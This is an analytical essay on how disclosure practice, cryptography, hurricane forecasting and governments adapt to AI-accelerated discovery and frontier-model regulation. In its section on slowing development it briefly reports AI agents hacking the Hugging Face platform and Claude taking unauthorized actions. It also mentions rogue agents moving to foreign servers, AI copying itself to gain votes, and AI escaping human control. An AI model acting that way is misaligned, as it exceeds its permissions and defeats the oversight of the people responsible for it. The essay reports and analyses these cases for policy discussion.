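Researchers who find a software flaw usually tell the maintainer privately and publish after a fixed period, which gives the maintainer time and a reason to fix it. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts that period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting in January 2027. The 90-day period was based on the assumptions that people wrote fixes at human speed and that nobody else would find the same flaw soon. Anthropic says neither assumption still holds.

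Anthropic's ledger supports the second point better than the first. Entries marked as duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600 in two months, which suggests that others often find the same flaws, although Anthropic updates the ledger in batches and some duplicates may be its own. The number of fixes barely rose in the same period. Shorter deadlines make sense if attackers will soon find the flaw anyway, but they don't give exhausted volunteers more time to fix it. Anthropic promises to include patches where it can, to agree on a pace with maintainers before sending large batches, and to allow more time for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure systems.

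#### Few flaws lead to attacks

Attackers use only a small share of published flaws. VulnCheck puts it at about 1.4% and says it has stayed steady, but the total has doubled, so a steady share means twice as many exploited flaws. The company's catalogue lists 1,363 for 2026 so far. If the share was also 1.4% in 2025, there were about 670 in that whole year. Talos finds a smaller rise, with additions to the American government's list of exploited flaws growing by 37% while published flaws grew by 105%. By that measure, the share fell by a third.

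The share is also unreliable. Zero Day Clock does not divide one count by the other, because more organizations can now issue identifiers, which inflates the count of published flaws but not the count of exploited ones. Some flaws published in October may also not be attacked until the following spring, so a year's share can rise after the year ends. VulnCheck's median time from publication to exploitation was 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 in 2025. The security company Rapid7 reported a far shorter time, with 71% of exploitation starting within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026). The two figures can't describe the same set of flaws, since 71% within a week would put the median below seven days.

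So far attackers have used even fewer of the flaws that AI finds. In July, Poireault (2026) reported in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* that attackers had exploited about 1% of them. VulnCheck counts two exploited CVEs among the 442 it credits to Anthropic. Garrity takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It could equally mean that defenders fixed the flaws before attackers could use them, which was the purpose of the project. Two cases are too few to tell which explanation is right.

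On these figures, the world gets more than 300 new flaws a day, and attackers use perhaps four. Defenders could cope with four if they knew which ones, so they need to sort the flaws. A June 2026 directive from the American cybersecurity agency CISA tells federal agencies to set deadlines based on whether the system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, and how much control it would give them. In the worst case, an agency has three days to install the fix and must check for a break-in. In *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, Abdullahi (2026) similarly advises companies to consider exposure and likely damage to the business as well as severity scores. These rules are good for users of software but don't help the maintainers, who still have to read each report before anyone can sort it.

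### Cryptography

Encryption protects bank transfers, medical records and state secrets. Replacing it takes many years, so a new weakness can be dangerous long before anyone can do much about it.

RSA, a common encryption method, relies on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a very large number. Researchers measure progress on factoring with a public list of challenge numbers. The record rose by 61 bits between 2009 and 2020, from 768 to 829. In September 2026 it rose by another 67 bits in two steps 16 days apart, even though each extra bit makes the problem harder. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that Eric Lu of Cognition reached 862 bits and Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896, both using AI agents that adapted existing software. Some of the jump may reflect how little people had worked on the problem since 2020.

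Weis said that many organisations with large numbers of AI chips could now break 1,024-bit keys. This caused less trouble than it might have because the US standards agency NIST had acted more than a decade earlier, telling federal bodies to stop using such keys for new digital signatures after 2013. Most RSA keys in use today have at least 2,048 bits, though some old equipment still uses shorter ones.

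The next replacement is under way. NIST's draft timetable from November 2024, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, proposed discouraging 2,048-bit RSA after 2030 and forbidding it after 2035. The dates are a response to the risk that large enough quantum computers could break RSA. They don't allow for AI finding weaknesses in RSA through ordinary mathematics. AI could also find weaknesses in the newer methods, which cryptographers have studied for less time.

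OpenAI and Anthropic told the American government about cryptographic weaknesses their models had found. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), the National Security Agency then asked both companies to pause such research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. The companies announced no pause in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, released on December 5. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

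Shafi Goldwasser, a founder of modern cryptography, replied with *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories.

The software ledger gives her some support, since other people do seem to find the same flaws before long. If a weakness stays secret for six months and the replacement takes ten years, secrecy covers a twentieth of the time needed. But a bank or an army could gain a great deal from using those six months to replace its most sensitive systems first, and publication can't be undone. Pausing research, unlike withholding results, would delay the discovery of weaknesses in the new methods, which are best found before everyone has adopted them.

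None of the parties is neutral. The NSA protects American communications and also intercepts foreign ones, so it can gain from a weakness that only it knows about. The companies sell the models whose research they would have to pause. Outsiders can't judge the claim that there is no immediate threat without seeing the findings, and everyone wants to be careful about publishing them.

### Hurricane forecasting

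The US National Hurricane Center took up AI quickly and with little apparent difficulty. According to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), the center began using AI models in June 2025, more than a year before *Nature* published Google DeepMind's model in August 2026. On average, that model's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, and the center ranks it among its best tools.

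The center could judge the new models quickly because each hurricane forecast gives the storm's position at set times, and a few days later anyone can measure how far off it was. The center issues a forecast every six hours, so a ten-day storm can produce 40, and the five-day predictions in about 20 of them can be checked before the storm is over. A drug company can wait years for a single result of comparable importance.

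In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, Lowry (2026) compared DeepMind's model with the center's official forecasts for the season up to September 6. The model predicted storms' paths more accurately, by up to 30% at five days, and their strength about as well. Forecasts of the same storm tend to share the same errors, so the evidence is weaker than the number of forecasts suggests. The comparison also ends before the season usually peaks. A model with the best average can still fail badly on an unusual storm, which is a good reason to keep people in charge, although a gap of up to 30% suggests that forecasters could have trusted the model more than they did.

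The center had little to reorganise. Its forecasters already compared several computer models and knew how each tended to perform, so they could add an AI model and keep using the others. AI improved one input to a forecast they were going to write anyway, without giving them more to read, so no backlog formed.

An extra day of reliable warning saves lives only if officials order evacuations earlier and residents leave. Evacuation is also limited by road capacity, which a better model doesn't change.

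### What made adjustment easy or hard

| Field | Rise in output | Who checks or acts | What is waiting | What people changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Eight times the old yearly record of major problems, in six months | Proof checkers, then mathematicians | Proofs that nobody has explained | Shared criteria for Lean proofs; a shorter Riemann proof |
| Software security | Twice as many recorded flaws as in 2025 | Maintainers, then everyone who runs the software | 4,866 reported flaws in one company's ledger | Public handling of minor flaws, shorter deadlines, sorting by risk |
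| Cryptography | 67 bits on the factoring record in a month, after 61 in a decade | Standards bodies and everyone who uses encryption | Systems that still rely on old methods | Restricted access to new findings |
| Hurricane forecasting | Five-day paths up to 30% more accurate than official forecasts | The weather, then forecasters | Nothing at the forecasting center | AI models added to the existing set |

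Easy checking helped mathematicians and forecasters cope with faster discovery, but it can't be the whole explanation, because a good demonstration can also quickly settle whether a software flaw is real. Unlike a checked theorem, which needs no further action, a confirmed flaw still needs a patch, which must then be installed on every affected machine.

It also matters who has to do the checking. Anthropic's staff shortened the Riemann proof, and comparing DeepMind's forecasts with the actual weather takes no extra work. At curl, volunteers spend their evenings checking reports that took the finder only some computing time. A finder who bears so little of the burden has no strong reason to send fewer or better reports, which may be why KIberblick's slower method stands out. Microsoft's fourteenfold increase suggests that fixing can speed up too when the organisation responsible for it has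 the money and the tools.

Delay is more dangerous when attackers are looking for the same thing. Mathematicians can take two years to award a prize, and a forecaster who distrusts a new model can ignore it for a season. But if a software maintainer puts aside a report of a security flaw, an attacker may find the flaw before it is fixed, and that risk grows as AI models improve.

Preparation also helped. Lean users had their four criteria, the hurricane center had its scores, and NIST had retired short keys years earlier. The curl team had a careful procedure too, but it was suited to only a few reports a week.

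Four cases can't show which of these features matters most, because the features overlap. Hurricane forecasting had easy checks, no attackers, a scoring system and no extra work for its staff, so any of these could explain why it adjusted easily. The cases are also recent. At the start of December, the Riemann proof was two weeks old and the dispute over cryptography had lasted only days.

These four cases are also a skewed sample. AI has sped up discovery first where computers can do most of the work and check most of the results, so these should be some of the easiest fields to adjust in, yet two of the four are already struggling. Nobody had to build a factory, recruit patients or pass a law before using the results. Even the hurricane forecast, which concerns a physical event, is only information. Slower fields give more warning, though. Regulators have years to prepare for a drug that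 enters trials today, while curl's maintainers had about a year as reports rose from four a week to ten a day.

None of these institutions has yet faced a high pace of discovery for long. Talos expects the surge in software flaws to level off once AI has worked through the old code, while Stenberg sees no end to it within several months. Both could be right. A backlog that clears in two years would be hard, and people could get through it with overtime and improvised rules, but compressed progress would keep new discoveries coming for a decade.

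## What would a century of change in ten years demand of governments?

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into the ten years after 1925. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925, and astronauts walk on the Moon in mid-1929. Physicists discover nuclear fission in 1926, and about 200 days later the United States tests an atomic bomb. The Second World War lasts about seven months. Thirty colonies become independent and write constitutions within a year.

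If events had moved ten times faster, the 13-day Cuban Missile Crisis would have been over in 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer a Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a different and much riskier course.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people wouldn't speed up along with technology. If everything sped up equally, history would turn out the same. They suggest imagining that technology advanced as it really did over the century, but everyone was awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

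Elections and parliamentary sessions follow the calendar, however fast technology moves. At ten times the usual pace, a law that takes three years to pass would arrive after 30 years' worth of change, and a president's four-year term would span 40. Legislators already have this problem on a smaller scale. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Legislators had to add rules for systems like it before the Act came into force in August 2024.

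The figures of 30 and 40 years are too high for much of what governments do. If firms and hospitals keep taking years to adopt new technology, a presidential term could span 40 years of discoveries but far less change in daily life. Faster discovery doesn't by itself make a crisis shorter, so the 31 hours are only an illustration of the pressure. But an attacker can use a new weapon or hacking tool without first retraining a large staff. Governments might therefore face new dangers at close to the tenfold pace while the benefits and tax revenue arrive much more slowly.

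### Decisions that crowd together

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a compressed century to bring many "grand challenges", developments that could decide how well the future goes. Some involve weapons. They calculate that one large aircraft hangar could hold a deadly insect-sized drone for every person on Earth, and a swarm of drones currently costs much less than a defence against it. Other challenges involve political power. Even a dictator depends on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, and an automated army would remove that check.

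Legislators would have little experience with some of the other questions, such as who pays when an AI agent causes damage, and whether a country must hand over a rogue agent that has moved to its servers. If AI systems turned out to have feelings, legislators would have to decide what rights to give them. If each copy got a vote, whichever system copied itself fastest would hold most of the political power. Countries might also race to claim resources in space, where an early lead could become permanent.

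*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that we can leave some of these questions, but not all, to later AI systems, which might be much wiser than we are. Some dangers may arrive before anyone has built an AI system that is capable and trustworthy enough to help. Some solutions, such as an agreement to share power, also work only if people adopt them early. Rivals may sign such an agreement while none of them knows who will win, but a country that had already won would have little reason to.

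This argument supports starting work early more than it supports settling the questions early. Nobody knows whether an AI system can suffer, and a law on AI rights written without that knowledge could be as hard to undo as one written in a hurry. Several of MacAskill and Moorhouse's recommendations leave such questions open. For example, they want democratic countries to share the world's datacentres and chip production among themselves, and they want governments to remove rules that make it needlessly hard for officials to use advanced AI.

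### Why legislation is slow

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) compares governments to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. Congress can take several years to act, and Amodei thinks AI could go from an amusing toy to the full "country of geniuses" in that time.

Amodei thinks governments often have good reasons to be slow. They have grave powers and usually shouldn't use them hastily. Regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated trade-offs, and people tend to understand a technology's effects only when it is too late to manage them easily. Congress passed the Patriot Act less than seven weeks after the September 11, 2001, attacks, then argued over the act's surveillance powers for most of the next two decades.

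Amodei worries that governments may act too late on AI itself, but in fields that AI speeds up, he worries more that regulators will hold back good products because they designed their procedures for a slower pace. He says a drug candidate typically spends seven to eight years in the American or European regulatory pipeline, and he expects a surge in new candidates to overload it. He suggests that drug agencies decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept, say, a computer's prediction of toxicity in place of some animal tests. They could then switch as soon as the predictions met that standard. If the predictions never met it, the agencies would have lost only the time they spent writing it.

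### Nineteen days in June

The American government showed in 2026 that it can act on AI within days if it doesn't need a new law. In June the Trump administration issued an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in Lawfare, concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice.

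Nineteen days is extremely fast compared with legislation, so slowness can't be the whole problem. More seriously, the government had no suitable procedure. Export controls exist to keep sensitive goods and knowledge from foreign rivals, so they are a poor way to decide whether a model is safe to release at home. The voluntary framework also looks less voluntary to a company that has seen the government take a competitor's products off the market.

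According to The Information, the administration was still refusing in early November to release information about its framework. Outsiders therefore can't easily judge whether the withdrawal prevented any harm, or what a developer should do to avoid another withdrawal. A government that improvises can keep up with fast-moving technology for a while, but companies and courts learn little from its decisions if they can't see the reasons.

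In his essay, published the same month, Amodei asked for a stronger version of the power the government used against his company, with rules about when to use it. He called the executive order an incremental step.

### Rules with set triggers

Legislators could save time by passing rules in advance that take effect when a specified event occurs. Amodei used to favour a more gradual approach, requiring developers to disclose their safety tests first and adding binding rules once the risks were clearer. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* called this dangerously naive for someone who expected powerful AI within a year or two. By June, Amodei had decided that disclosure was no longer enough.

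Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a set of proposals released alongside his essay, would let the government block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. The rules would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year developing it. The Decoder reports that these companies would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days. At a tenfold pace, even a six-month interval, which is quick for a regulator, would cover five years of change.

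A computing threshold that makes sense today can soon become too high. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls about threefold a year. A model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train now would therefore take about a ninth of that in two years, and a company could train it without triggering the rules. The threshold would still cover the leading models, since GPT-4 already took about twice 10²⁵ operations. But it would miss later models that needed less computing power to reach abilities that had been dangerous enough to regulate two years earlier.

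Triggers based on what a model can do would last longer, but they do little if the company they restrain can rewrite them. Anthropic's safety policy once required the company to pause or delay training if a model's abilities outran its safety measures. Firstpost reports that the company removed that requirement in the third version of the policy, released in February 2026. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*, the company now promises a delay only if its leaders believe both that Anthropic is ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

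A law is harder to rewrite than a company's policy, but that also makes its mistakes harder to correct. Amodei says Anthropic learned from its own policy that, with a fixed list of requirements, it was likely to spend 95% of its compliance effort on things that turned out to matter very little, while some of the biggest risks weren't on the list. The company could change its list, but Congress might need years to change one written into law, so a law with triggers should probably let an agency update the numbers and tests within limits that Congress sets.

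Liability law avoids some of this difficulty because it doesn't require anyone to predict the danger. A company that carelessly causes harm has to pay for it, whatever the kind of harm. Anthropic (2026) says in its framework that obeying a federal law should not by itself protect a developer from claims under state law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability is vital but says it isn't enough on its own. No company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the worst risks.

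### AI inside agencies and courts

If AI speeds up the work that governments have to respond to, officials could use AI to speed up their own work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that AI could predict the effects of a policy, check claims and arguments, and help rivals find agreements that none of them would have found alone. A drug agency that received ten times as many applications could have AI read the files and draft questions about them.

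How much time AI could save a government depends on how much of its work is analysis and drafting. Suppose, for illustration, that a law takes three years, half spent on analysis and drafting and half on consultation, bargaining and votes. By Amdahl's law, making the first half instant would still leave 18 months, which is 15 years of change at a tenfold pace. Legislators could shorten the bargaining too, but bargaining gives the people who will live under the law a say in it.

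Courts have a similar problem, and the government is often a party to the case. Amodei proposes that anyone facing legal or regulatory action should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's. Without such a right, a faster court might let the better-equipped side win sooner. But equally capable AIs may still not judge independently, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. The citizen's AI, the prosecutor's AI and the judge's AI could all misread a case in the same way.

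The most serious objection to putting AI in government is that human officials are a safeguard as well as a source of delay. A clerk can leak an illegal order and a soldier can refuse one, but obedient AI would do neither. Amodei wants autonomous weapons to answer to courts and legislatures as well as to commanders, possibly through a legal panel that can switch them off. An agency could have AI draft decisions and still require a person to sign them, but the signature would add very little protection if that person had to sign 500 a day and lacked the time to disagree.

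### Permission in stages

A regulator who can't predict how a product will perform can let a few people use it and extend permission as the results come in. Utah is trying this with AI prescriptions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a service from Nolla Health whose AI can prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin.

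Physicians reduce their oversight in three stages. For the first 100 patients, they approve every prescription before it takes effect. For the next 400, they review each decision afterwards. After that, they check a weekly sample.

The legal basis is an agreement that suspends particular rules for one company. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the state grants this relief for 12 months from the day the service opens, but explicitly does not endorse the technology. All other laws still apply, and a patient who suffers physical harm can seek compensation under them. If the law changes during the year, the state can require new terms. An office can negotiate terms this specific for each product, which a legislature could hardly do by writing laws.

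Utah measures its stages in patients rather than months, so they finish faster when demand is high, but they can also finish too soon. If 500 people signed up in the first week, the two strictest stages would be over before most patients could tell whether their cream was working. And even if none of the 500 suffered a particular harm, that harm could still affect as many as one patient in about 170. A minimum period for each stage would fix the first problem but would slow the process somewhat.

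The office could also become the bottleneck. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that Utah added this pilot at the same time as two other health pilots, one for prescription refills and one for pelvic floor therapy care plans. Three pilots are manageable, but three hundred would need many more staff, or rules general enough to cover whole groups of products.

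Staged permission works for acne cream because the first mistakes are likely to be small and doctors can correct them, but it doesn't work for a danger that one user can spread to everybody. If a developer publishes a model that can design a deadly virus, no regulator can limit it to the first 100 users and check for harm. Governments need a different method for such dangers and have to identify them in advance.

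### Slowing development

Companies or courts could slow AI development so that governments wouldn't need to act as quickly. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI's abilities should improve more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up, though he said progress would still seem fast. AI companies had already paused some work after accidents. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in one kind of training after its agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

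Anthropic went further in November, when Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he says the delay is mainly to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as people intend. He says no incident prompted the decision. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that more than 100 technical employees have moved from improving the models' abilities to projects such as alignment.

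Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). The wait alone would still allow 26 generations of models a year. It would slow development only if AI began to improve itself extremely fast, which is when people would most need time to examine each new model.

Anthropic gave something up by delaying training, so the delay is better evidence of sincerity than another warning would be. It came 11 days after the company's stock market debut, which raised a record $81 billion, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). But outsiders can't check whether the company would otherwise have been ready to start training in November.

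Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to leaving such decisions to AI companies. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A company in the lead can gain from a rule that slows everyone equally. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic's earlier appeal, in June, came days after it had reportedly filed for its share sale. Amodei's November essay proposes legislation that would place outside evaluators inside AI companies, limit how fast AI can improve itself, and create a power to block models whose safety hasn't kept up with their abilities.

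Foreign competition is a harder problem, because even an American law wouldn't slow Chinese companies. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up between a ninth and a quarter of that lead, and waiting three years for a law would take at least three times as long as the whole lead. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier", Part 2*, Lifland (2026) concludes that small delays aren't enough. He thinks making AI very safe would take many years of slower development, which would probably require a deal with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show that the United States was serious, and resume only if negotiations failed.

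Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He wants to negotiate with China on safety while using export controls to keep it short of chips, and he welcomes a new hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Lifland's timetable suits slow governments better, but it depends on an agreement nobody has reached. It would also delay new medicines, and people would die of diseases that faster AI might have helped cure.

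Some campaigners have gone to court instead. On November 12, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking for a halt to further development of the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings about the danger to humanity. A court order would bind the companies, unlike a voluntary delay, but a judge would have to settle a question of national policy under a law about business conduct. The case could also discourage executives from voicing their worries publicly, since the plaintiffs are using such warnings as evidence against them.

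### Resilience and reform

A government can also prepare for dangers it fails to prevent. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. Kapoor and Narayanan also made the case for slow diffusion in *AI as Normal Technology*. All three expect very capable models to remain widely available, so governments can't rely only on restricting AI to trusted users.

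The "quadrant" in the title comes from a chart that sorts people by how seriously they take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects. One corner is for people who expect superintelligence to overcome all obstacles, and the opposite corner is for those who treat existing institutions as fixed and try to make technology fit them. Kapoor and colleagues want more people to take both the technology and the bottlenecks seriously, and they have founded a research organisation, STABL, to do so.

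Kapoor and colleagues use drug trials as their main example. They ask how to make the trials faster, for instance by doing more of the testing in computer simulations. People who think AI will soon cure nearly every disease may forget that trials take years, and sceptics may assume that pointing this out settles the argument.

That is very close to what Amodei asked drug agencies to prepare for in June. Kapoor and colleagues nevertheless link to his 2024 essay and use its prediction of a compressed century as an example of ignoring bottlenecks. This seems unfair, because the essay named five limits on what intelligence can achieve. They and Amodei disagree about how quickly the bottlenecks will ease but agree on much of what governments should do about them.

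They also see limits to slowing down. A slower pace can give people more time, but those who only want to preserve things as they are may not use it to improve anything. Kapoor and colleagues cite resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers.

Neely (2026), in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, acknowledges that organisations that redesign themselves quickly can break controls they later wish they had kept. He replies that doing nothing isn't neutral, because the tools arrive anyway and people then use them according to old habits. This is convincing for an approval that exists only out of habit, but less so for a drug trial, where a step that looks wasteful may be the one that catches a rare harm. Agencies could run the old and new methods side by side for a while, as hurricane forecasters did with AI, and drop the old one only after comparing the results.

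Resilience protects much better against some dangers than others. Anthropic recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA, watching for unusual outbreaks, stockpiling protective equipment and replacing outdated software in essential services. These measures would be useful even if AI progress stalled, because natural epidemics and ordinary hackers would remain. But Amodei notes that attackers have a strong advantage in biology, so good preparation might limit an engineered epidemic without stopping it. Anthropic admits that plans for coping with AI systems that escape human control are less developed.

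Many of these defences take years to build. A government can order protective masks in an afternoon, but factories need time to make them, and replacing an old encryption method can take a decade. If change came ten times faster, work that began only after a danger appeared would often finish too late, so governments would have to pay for some defences against threats that might never come.
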